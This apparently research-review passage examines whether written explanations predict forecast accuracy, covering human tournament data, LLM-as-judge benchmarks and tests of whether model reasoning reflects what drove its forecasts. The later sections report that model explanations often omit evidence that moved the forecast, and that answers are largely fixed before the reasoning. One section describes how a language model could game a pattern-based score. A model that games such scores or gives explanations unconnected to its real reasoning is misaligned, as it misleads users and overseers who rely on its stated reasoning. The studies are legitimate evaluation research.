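An average explanation scores −0.045, because the average forecast had a slightly worse Brier score than the crowd's. Each weight is the change in the score when a pattern is one standard deviation stronger. If an explanation is one standard deviation above average in extreme confidence and one below average in how well it fits its own probability, its score is −0.045 − 0.019 − 0.023 = −0.087. The method therefore predicts that the forecast's Brier score will be 0.087 worse than the crowd's.

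Two of the patterns in the table express certainty, but their weights have opposite signs. When patterns overlap, each one's weight in a regression depends on the others, so a single weight doesn't show what a pattern would predict by itself.

Taken one at a time, most of the patterns were related to accuracy in the way the researchers had predicted. Verifiable facts, concrete reasoning and attention to the time remaining went with better accuracy, while gut feeling, vague generalities and oversimplification went with worse accuracy. Looking only at the case at hand and ignoring past ones also went with worse accuracy across a whole season. Of the 23 patterns clearly linked to the accuracy of single forecasts, 21 had the predicted direction, as did 34 of the 36 clearly linked to the accuracy of forecasters.

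The labels are less reliable than the total. When GPT-4o judged each pattern in a separate request, it reported a clear mismatch between forecast and explanation in 497 of 500 cases. It reported far fewer when it judged all sixty patterns together, probably because the neighbouring descriptions helped it tell similar patterns apart.

### How well the score predicted accuracy

The researchers compared their score with one built the same way from older text analysis. The older analysis used 122 features, such as counts of emotional words and the output of the 2022 program for recognising comparisons. The table shows the correlations with accuracy.

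| What the score predicts | Sixty patterns | Older text analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single forecast | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Accuracy of a forecaster over a season | 0.51 | 0.39 |

Some of this advantage may not come from the explanations. GPT-4o received each forecaster's probability along with the text, while the older methods analysed only the text. The pattern with the largest weight depends on that probability. GPT-4o's training data also covered the years in which the events took place, so some outcomes may have influenced its analysis. A later test on newer questions makes the concern about training data less serious.

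A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in scores, but even a perfect judge of forecasts would have a low correlation with the results of single questions, because each outcome depends partly on luck. Suppose every event has a true chance of 70%, the crowd always says 60%, and the forecasts being judged are half 70% and half 50%. On average, the 70% forecasts have a Brier score 0.01 better than the crowd's, and the 50% forecasts have one 0.03 worse. On any one question, though, the difference from the crowd varies around these averages with a standard deviation of about 0.09. A judge who could always tell the two kinds of forecast apart would therefore have a correlation of only 0.21 with the results.

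Averaging removes much of this luck. If each forecaster in the example answered 30 independent questions and always gave the same probability, the perfect judge's correlation would rise to 0.77. This is the main reason the real correlations are so much higher for forecasters than for forecasts. Real forecasts differ from one another by more than 20 points, so the limit for them is probably higher than in the example, and the example doesn't show that 0.19 is close to it.

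### Weak explanations are easier to recognise

Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by their pattern scores. Brier scores were 0.13 worse than the crowd's in the lowest group, but only 0.04 worse in the third-lowest. They improved by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. Among forecasters, accuracy improved by 0.24 standard deviations across the bottom three groups, 0.12 across the middle three and 0.08 across the top three.

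The pattern with the largest weight, whether an explanation fits its probability, helps explain this. Nearly every explanation fits at least partly, so a good fit is almost no evidence of accuracy, while a bad fit identifies a few careless forecasts. Several other patterns with large weights describe faults, such as extreme confidence. A reader can see that an argument is one-sided or contradicts its probability, but can't tell from a competent explanation whether the forecaster missed an important fact or should have said 80% instead of 70%.

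A user of the method can therefore reject the worst explanations with some confidence, but has little reason to prefer an excellent score to a decent one. The researchers saw the same limit when they tried to improve a crowd's forecast. They kept only the ten or twenty forecasts with the best explanations from the first thirty on each question. This hardly improved the median, which a few bad forecasts barely affect. Choosing people by the average quality of all their explanations worked better.

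### Comparison with a track record

For the next test, the researchers fitted the weights on one season and used them to predict accuracy in the following season. They compared the pattern score with other information an organiser might have about the same 990 forecasters.

| Information | Correlation with a forecaster's accuracy | Correlation with a single forecast's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.70 | 0.13 |
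| Size of a forecaster's revisions (smaller is better) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Pattern score | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Older text analysis | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Length of explanations | 0.30 | 0.03 |

Past accuracy is clearly the best guide to how accurate a forecaster is overall. The pattern score was slightly better at judging a single forecast, presumably because it uses what the person wrote about that question, while a track record is the same for every question they answer.

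The pattern score is practical because it doesn't require any outcomes from the forecaster being judged. A track record takes a season to build, and the size of a forecaster's revisions is unknown until they have made a few. A reader can score an explanation on the day it appears for less than one US cent. But the figure of 0.55 describes an average over at least five explanations, so a single explanation from an unknown person is much weaker evidence about their skill.

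### What human readers reward

Most people judge a forecast's explanation by reading it. In *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting*, Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues (2017) distinguished how highly users rated a forecasting comment from whether it influenced or improved anyone's forecast. Karvetski and colleagues later asked whether people who write higher-rated explanations also forecast more accurately.

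In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated some of the explanations from 1 to 5. The raters had already answered the same questions, so they knew the subject, but they did not see the writer's probability. The analysis covered 58,104 ratings of 5,190 explanations.

| What the measure predicts | Pattern score | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single forecast | 0.23 | 0.07 |
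| Accuracy of a forecaster | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The gap for single forecasts is large and well established, but the gap for forecasters was measured in only 141 people and could be due to chance.

The raters recognised many of the features associated with accuracy, giving higher marks to facts and concrete reasoning and lower marks to vagueness and gut feeling. But they also rewarded length. The square root of the word count, used so that a few very long texts wouldn't dominate, had a correlation of 0.62 with their ratings and almost none with the accuracy of the forecast. Extreme confidence was the strongest warning sign of an inaccurate forecast, but it made almost no difference to the ratings once the other patterns were accounted for.

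The raters also disagreed with one another. Two raters agreed on whether an explanation scored above 3 only 69% of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.12. This disagreement probably isn't the main reason for the weak link between ratings and accuracy, because each explanation had about eleven ratings on average, and averaging removes much of the disagreement.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the raters. They never saw the forecast probabilities, so they could not check whether the explanations fitted them. They were asked how useful each explanation was and how well it applied the tournament's training checklist, which included looking for comparisons and considering other people's views, but not which forecasts would prove accurate.

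### A second set of forecasts

In a later experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, human readers had a different task and did better. Participants estimated quantities that became known in the summer of 2025, then read one another's explanations and rated how helpful each was for revising their own forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues applied the unchanged weights from the old tournament to 42,809 of these explanations.

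| What the measure predicts | Pattern score | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single forecast | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Accuracy of a forecaster | 0.46 | 0.33 |

GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so it could not have memorised these outcomes. The pattern score still did almost as well as in the tournament, so memory is unlikely to explain the earlier results. However, the evidence is narrower than the number of explanations suggests, because they all concern the same 24 questions. A surprising outcome on one question would affect the scores of thousands of explanations.

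For single forecasts, human readers now did slightly better than the pattern score. The new instructions may be part of the reason, but the questions, the participants and the way they expressed their forecasts were also different. Human ratings still separated good forecasts from better ones in the upper two thirds of the range, where the pattern score barely did. People may notice something in strong explanations that the sixty patterns don't cover.

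Using both measures would be better than choosing between them, because their correlation with each other was only 0.26. The published figures imply that the best weighted combination would have a correlation of about 0.22 with the accuracy of single forecasts. Length remained a distraction, with a correlation of 0.53 with the helpfulness ratings, higher than any of the sixty patterns.

### When writers aim at the patterns

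None of these forecasters could have written their explanations to suit the sixty patterns, because the researchers had not yet published the patterns. Once a score has consequences, writers have a reason to imitate the features that raise it. The patterns would then remain useful only if imitating them also improved the forecasts.

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment from the old tournament's last season that came close to testing this. Organisers randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different forms of accountability, judging some on their accuracy and others on how well their explanations followed the training checklist. Karvetski and colleagues (2022) give average results for trained forecasters, with accuracy in standard deviations above the average forecaster.

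| Trained forecasters | Words per explanation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 46 | 0.01 |
| Working alone, judged on explanations | 62 | 0.00 |
| In teams | 54 | 0.21 |
| In teams, judged on explanations | 73 | 0.18 |

People who knew that their explanations would count wrote about a third more, but their forecasts were no better. In a regression on data from all four years, this kind of accountability improved accuracy by an estimated 0.04 standard deviations. It also increased the use of comparisons with past cases, the feature that had tracked accuracy best. With length held constant, the increase was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Being a superforecaster was associated with the same increase in comparisons, but with a gain in accuracy of 0.23 standard deviations, nearly six times as large.

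The 2026 paper found similar evidence in a course on probability, to which the tournament had randomly assigned some new forecasters. The 214 people who took it used more statistical reasoning and more facts than the 199 who didn't, and wrote 43 words per explanation instead of 29. Their accuracy was almost identical, at −0.12 and −0.13. A sample of this size could miss a benefit of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the 2022 paper found a benefit of 0.09 from training in a larger group. Teaching people to reason in these ways may well improve their forecasts, but the course had a much clearer effect on their explanations.

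Deliberate imitation would probably make the score even less informative. Anyone can delete "I feel", mention the deadline and add a paragraph that begins with "however" without reconsidering the probability. A language model could do this in seconds if a user gave it the sixty descriptions. It could also satisfy the most heavily weighted pattern by writing one explanation that fits 20% and another that fits 80%. Since the score mainly detects obvious faults, a writer who always avoids them would score in the upper range, where it is a weak indicator of accuracy. Ordinary text from a language model may already score that high, although Karvetski and colleagues studied only human forecasters.

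Claims that a reader can check are harder to fake than a balanced tone. A reader can check "The last known launch was in 2017" in minutes with a search, so a forecaster who invents such a fact risks being caught. But even a true and relevant fact may not have influenced the forecast, because people can choose a probability first and look for reasons afterwards.

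## Testing the explanations that models write

When a person explains a forecast poorly, the forecast is more likely to be poor, because people who reason carelessly often write carelessly too. The sixty patterns that Karvetski and colleagues measured were useful mainly as warnings of poor forecasts. However, a language model can easily cite a base rate, weigh both sides and mention the deadline in every explanation, whether or not it forecasts well. Its explanation may also leave out whatever determined the probability it gave.

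One experiment suggests that a model's explanation and its forecast can be only loosely connected, because asking for fuller reasoning gave readers more text to judge but didn't make the forecasts more accurate on average. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a live benchmark with questions from the prediction market Kalshi, in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*. They asked 12 models, some of them the same model with different settings, for forecasts with a short explanation, and then again with instructions to set out their reasoning in full. With the fuller reasoning, six of the Brier scores improved, six got worse, and the average change was 0.0006.

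### Language models as judges

Someone who has thousands of explanations but no outcomes yet can ask another language model to grade the explanations. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026), by researchers at the private firm Blossom AI, tested how stable such grades are. The researchers had four models trade cryptocurrencies. Each model received an hour of prices, its current holdings and a set of limits on its trading, then chose its trades and wrote a rationale. Three of the four models graded 1,000 of these decisions from 1 to 5 on six criteria, along with 100 rationales that the researchers had planted as a check.

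The researchers measured agreement between the judges with a version of Cohen's kappa that counts scores of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5. Overall agreement was 0.72, but it varied widely between criteria.

| Criterion | Agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Coherence of the trades | 0.94 |
| Fit with the risks | 0.88 |
| Handling of uncertainty | 0.79 |
| Size of the positions | 0.76 |
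| Use of information | 0.60 |
| Awareness of the trading limits | 0.20 |

Vague wording seems to explain part of the problem with the last criterion. The researchers rewrote the criterion so that a grade of 5 required explicit arithmetic, such as the cash left after a trade, and had GPT-5.5 grade 120 decisions again. The average grade fell by 0.42 points, and Qwen3 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 in first place on this criterion. The original wording had apparently led to higher grades for rationales that discussed the limits than for rationales that checked the numbers.

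Half of the planted rationales were long, confident and wrong. The other half were correct but no longer than 60 words, with at least three facts from the data and no hedging.

| Rationales | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.35 |
| Short and correct | 1.54 |
| Long, confident and wrong | 1.44 |

The judges gave low grades to confident errors, so they weren't simply rewarding length and confidence. But they graded the short, correct rationales 2.81 points below the ordinary ones and almost as low as the wrong ones.

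Chang and colleagues describe this as a penalty that starts below about 60 words. Length alone is an unlikely cause, because their figures show that 84% of the ordinary rationales Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote were also under 60 words, yet its average grade was within 0.02 points of those for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3. The planted rationales also contained no hedging, and one criterion was how well a rationale handled uncertainty, so the judges may have been applying the criteria as written. Either way, a low grade did not mean that the reasoning was wrong.

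Relying on a single judge would have made the differences between models look more certain than they were. With Claude as the only judge, 27 of 36 comparisons looked statistically significant, but only 20 did with all three judges. All three judges ranked Claude first, and it stayed first when the researchers left out the grades Claude had given. The judges disagreed about the order of the other three models.

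*ValueBlindBench* shows how much the judges agreed with one another. It did not compare their grades with profits, so it does not show whether the rationales they preferred led to better investments.

### Grades and accuracy

Prophet Arena has both grades and outcomes. Claude Sonnet 4 graded each explanation from 1 to 5 on its choice of sources, the evidence it drew from them, how it combined that evidence, whether its probability followed from its reasoning, and how well it recognized uncertainty. The table compares the average grades of five models with their Brier scores on all 1,367 events and on a random sample of 100.

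| Model | Average grade | Brier score, all events | Brier score, 100 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.88 | 0.184 | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 0.197 | 0.166 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 0.189 | 0.186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.41 | 0.194 | 0.173 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.68 | 0.219 | 0.196 |

The best and worst forecasters here also received the best and worst grades, but the order of the middle three depends on which set of events the Brier scores come from. Across all 11 models and settings with published grades, the rank correlation between grades and accuracy on the full set is about 0.89. General ability probably explains much of this correlation, and may also explain much of the link between consistency and accuracy.

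These figures compare averages for each model, so they can't show whether a single model's better-graded explanations come with its better forecasts. A reader who always uses the same model needs to know that.

Yang and colleagues also had people grade 170 of the explanations without seeing the judge's grades. The two sets of grades differed by 0.42 points on average, and more than 94% were within one point of each other. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers did not correct for chance agreement. Two graders who picked 3 or 4 at random would always be within one point of each other.

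In *TFRBench*, Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues (2026) also found that models with better-graded reasoning tended to have smaller errors, in this case when forecasting numerical series such as electricity use and share prices. But the judge compared each model's reasoning with a reference explanation, and the system that wrote the references could look up events from the forecast period. The researchers also kept only references that had produced an accurate forecast. Nobody could prepare such a reference before the outcome was known, so the result doesn't show that a judge could have recognised good reasoning that early.

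The same experiments show that writing out the reasoning can make a forecast worse. Reasoning reduced Gemini 3 Pro's error on solar power from 1.04 to 0.83 but raised its error on Amazon's share price from 0.72 to 1.11, on a scale where anything below 1 beats repeating the last cycle of the data. Ahamed and colleagues call this "narrative bias", meaning that models invent causes for largely random movements and then base their forecasts on those causes.

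A model may also be easier to persuade than a human judge. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected plausibility ratings for 200 answers to common-sense questions, with and without model-written arguments for or against each answer. The arguments changed the ratings of both people and models, but models were more sensitive to them.

### Removing evidence to see what changes

A grade can at best show whether an explanation is convincing. To find out whether it describes the real causes of a forecast, a researcher can change the evidence and see whether the forecast and the explanation change together. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, did this with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that the company Eternis trained to forecast. The questions came from the dataset that Chandak and colleagues built for OpenForecaster,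 and most came with five news articles. The test had four steps:

1. The model answered a question three times with all the articles, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave.
2. They removed one article and had the model answer three more times.
3. They measured how far the average probability had moved.
4. They measured how much the wording of the reasoning had changed, and subtracted the amount by which it normally varies when the model answers the same prompt again.

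The researchers removed 1,303 articles in this way, one at a time, across 354 questions. In 460 cases the probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those cases, or 23%, the reasoning changed no more than it would have between two runs on the same prompt, so someone reading the explanation would not have learned that the missing article mattered. Across all removals, the rank correlation between the change in probability and the change in wording was only 0.22.

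The 23% figure is rough because some of the 107 cases may be noise. If each stated probability varied between runs with a standard deviation of ten points, two averages of three runs each would differ by more than five points over half the time, even if the article had no influence. The measure of wording is also crude. It counts shared words and characters, so changing one important sentence may hardly affect it.

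The model's reasoning was much more likely to disclose the influence of evidence that the researchers added. For each of 489 questions, they had Claude Sonnet write one misleading article and placed it among the other articles. In 81% of cases the forecast moved and the reasoning cited the false article, while in 15% the reasoning mentioned the article but the forecast did not follow it. The forecast followed the article without any mention of it in the reasoning in only 12 cases. A reader could have looked up the cited article and found that it was false, so the explanations were useful, but the forecasts were bad because the model relied on almost anything plausible.

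Anyone can try a simple version of the removal test on a chatbot by asking for the forecast several times with a particular article and several times without it, each time in a new conversation. If the average probability changes by much more than the usual variation between replies, the article affects the forecast, even if the explanation omits it or describes it as unimportant.

### Reading the model's internal activations

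As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. Sarfati and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict from these numbers whether the model's answer would be right. A classifier's output is a second estimate of confidence, separate from the probability the model writes down.

The classifier's estimate was better calibrated than the model's own. On 302 test questions, each answered ten times, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.044 for the classifier and 0.093 for the model's stated probability. When the model stated a probability of about 93%, its answers were right only 70% of the time. But both estimates were equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones. The classifier therefore seems to have reduced overconfidence without adding information, and a simple rule that lowered the model's high probabilities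 might have worked about as well.

The researchers then used a classifier to check the explanations. Its output correlated at 0.57 with changes in the stated probability and moved in the same direction 84% of the time. The 0.57 isn't directly comparable with the 0.22 for the written reasoning, though the researchers contrast the two. It covers 1,792 cases, including the planted articles, while the 0.22 covers only the 1,303 removals. The planted articles may have moved forecasts further, which would make any correlation easier to detect. The classifier also produces a probability, so its output is closer to the stated probability than a measure of similar wording is.

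The 107 cases in which the reasoning barely changed provide more useful evidence. The classifier's output still moved by 6.5 points on average, and in the same direction as the forecast 79% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This suggests that a classifier can reveal some changes that the explanation doesn't. But it can't show which article caused a change, and it requires access to the activations, which users of most commercial chatbots don't have.

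### Answers reached before the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the reasoning appears to produce the answer. Sarfati and colleagues tested whether it does, using a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the Eternis model. They inserted an empty reasoning section after each question, so the model had to answer immediately, and compared that answer with the one it usually gave after reasoning.

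The model's immediate answer matched its answer after reasoning on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two other sets. Its confidence in the two answers was also strongly correlated, at 0.90 on the test questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning led to the right one in just 4% of cases.

In most cases, then, the model could have given its answer without the argument that appeared to lead to it. The argument can still be correct, just as a person who already knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can give a correct proof of it. Many forecasting questions also have an obvious favourite that any method would find. The answer changed on about a third of the questions, so the reasoning sometimes had an effect. But a long explanation is not evidence that the model considered many possibilities before it chose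 an answer.

These results come from two small models, and the removal test used only the smaller one. Reasoning may have more or less influence on the answers of the leading models, which are far more capable. Both companies behind the study also have an interest in the results. Eternis built the forecasting models. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, owns the automated research platform that ran the experiments under human supervision.

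### What explanations do to readers

Even an explanation that doesn't reflect the causes of a forecast could help readers if it contains facts they didn't know. The best-known test of AI help in forecasting is a trial by Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*. In November 2023, 991 people forecast six quantities for the end of the year, such as the exchange rate of the rouble and the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three chatbots:

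- a careful assistant, which was GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster;
- a deliberately poor assistant, which was the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates;
- an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

The table shows average errors, in units based on the spread of errors in the third group. The last column leaves out one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, because it had a large effect on the results.

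| Assistant | Average error, six questions | Average error, five questions |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Deliberately poor | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Gave no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |

Both forecasting assistants clearly helped, and there was no statistically significant difference between them with all six questions included. The careful assistant was significantly better when the researchers excluded the Bitcoin question, but they decided on that comparison only after seeing the data.

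The poor assistant's success is surprising because its own forecasts were very inaccurate. When the researchers asked it directly, it overestimated the number of migrants by 471% and the number of AI papers on a research website by 322%. The careful assistant was off by 20% and 55% on the same questions. Some people probably ignored the poor assistant's more absurd numbers.

Another likely reason is that the third group included people who guessed wildly. On the number of flights in operation worldwide, the poor assistant's forecast was 46% too high, yet its users had an average error of only 0.03, compared with 0.39 in the third group. Any number of roughly the right size is a great help to someone with no idea of the answer. The trial therefore shows that a forecasting assistant can prevent large errors, but not that the assistants' arguments were good. It also doesn't separate the effect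 of the explanations from that of the numbers, because each assistant supplied both.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which adding explanations to predictions didn't make people's decisions more accurate than the predictions alone did, though the predictions came from a machine-learning classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. The 2026 paper also notes that research on AI explanations still mostly concerns trust and reliance, and rarely measures how well people decide.

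An explanation that only adds confidence makes the reader's forecast worse if the original probability was sound. If an event has a 70% chance and a vivid explanation persuades the reader that the chance is 85%, the reader's expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to about 0.23.

Talking with a model may also make people more accurate but still no better than the model alone. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants answered 72 questions before and after a conversation with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. The probability they gave to the model's guess rose from 53% to 81%, slightly more than its accuracy justified.

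*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a much larger benefit. People answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with the help of a model that was right 60% of the time.

| Measure | AI answer only | AI answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was right | 62.5% | 89.2% |
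| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 27.5% | 47.5% |

Here the explanations helped people recognise the model's errors as well as its correct answers, perhaps because of the type of question. A logic question contains everything needed to check an argument, so a reader can find the faulty step. A reader of a forecast can check the facts it cites, but not whether the model gave them the right weight or missed something important. Forecasts that depend on a calculation or a quoted rule are closer to logic questions, so explanations may be more useful for them.

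Readers are more confident in a model's explanation when it is longer, much as people gave higher ratings to longer human explanations. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found this on questions with known answers, even when the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate. People also overestimated the accuracy of the model's ordinary answers. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people judged its accuracy better and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Developers could try the same with forecasts by using a classifier like the one that Sarfati and colleagues trained, and matching the wording to its output.
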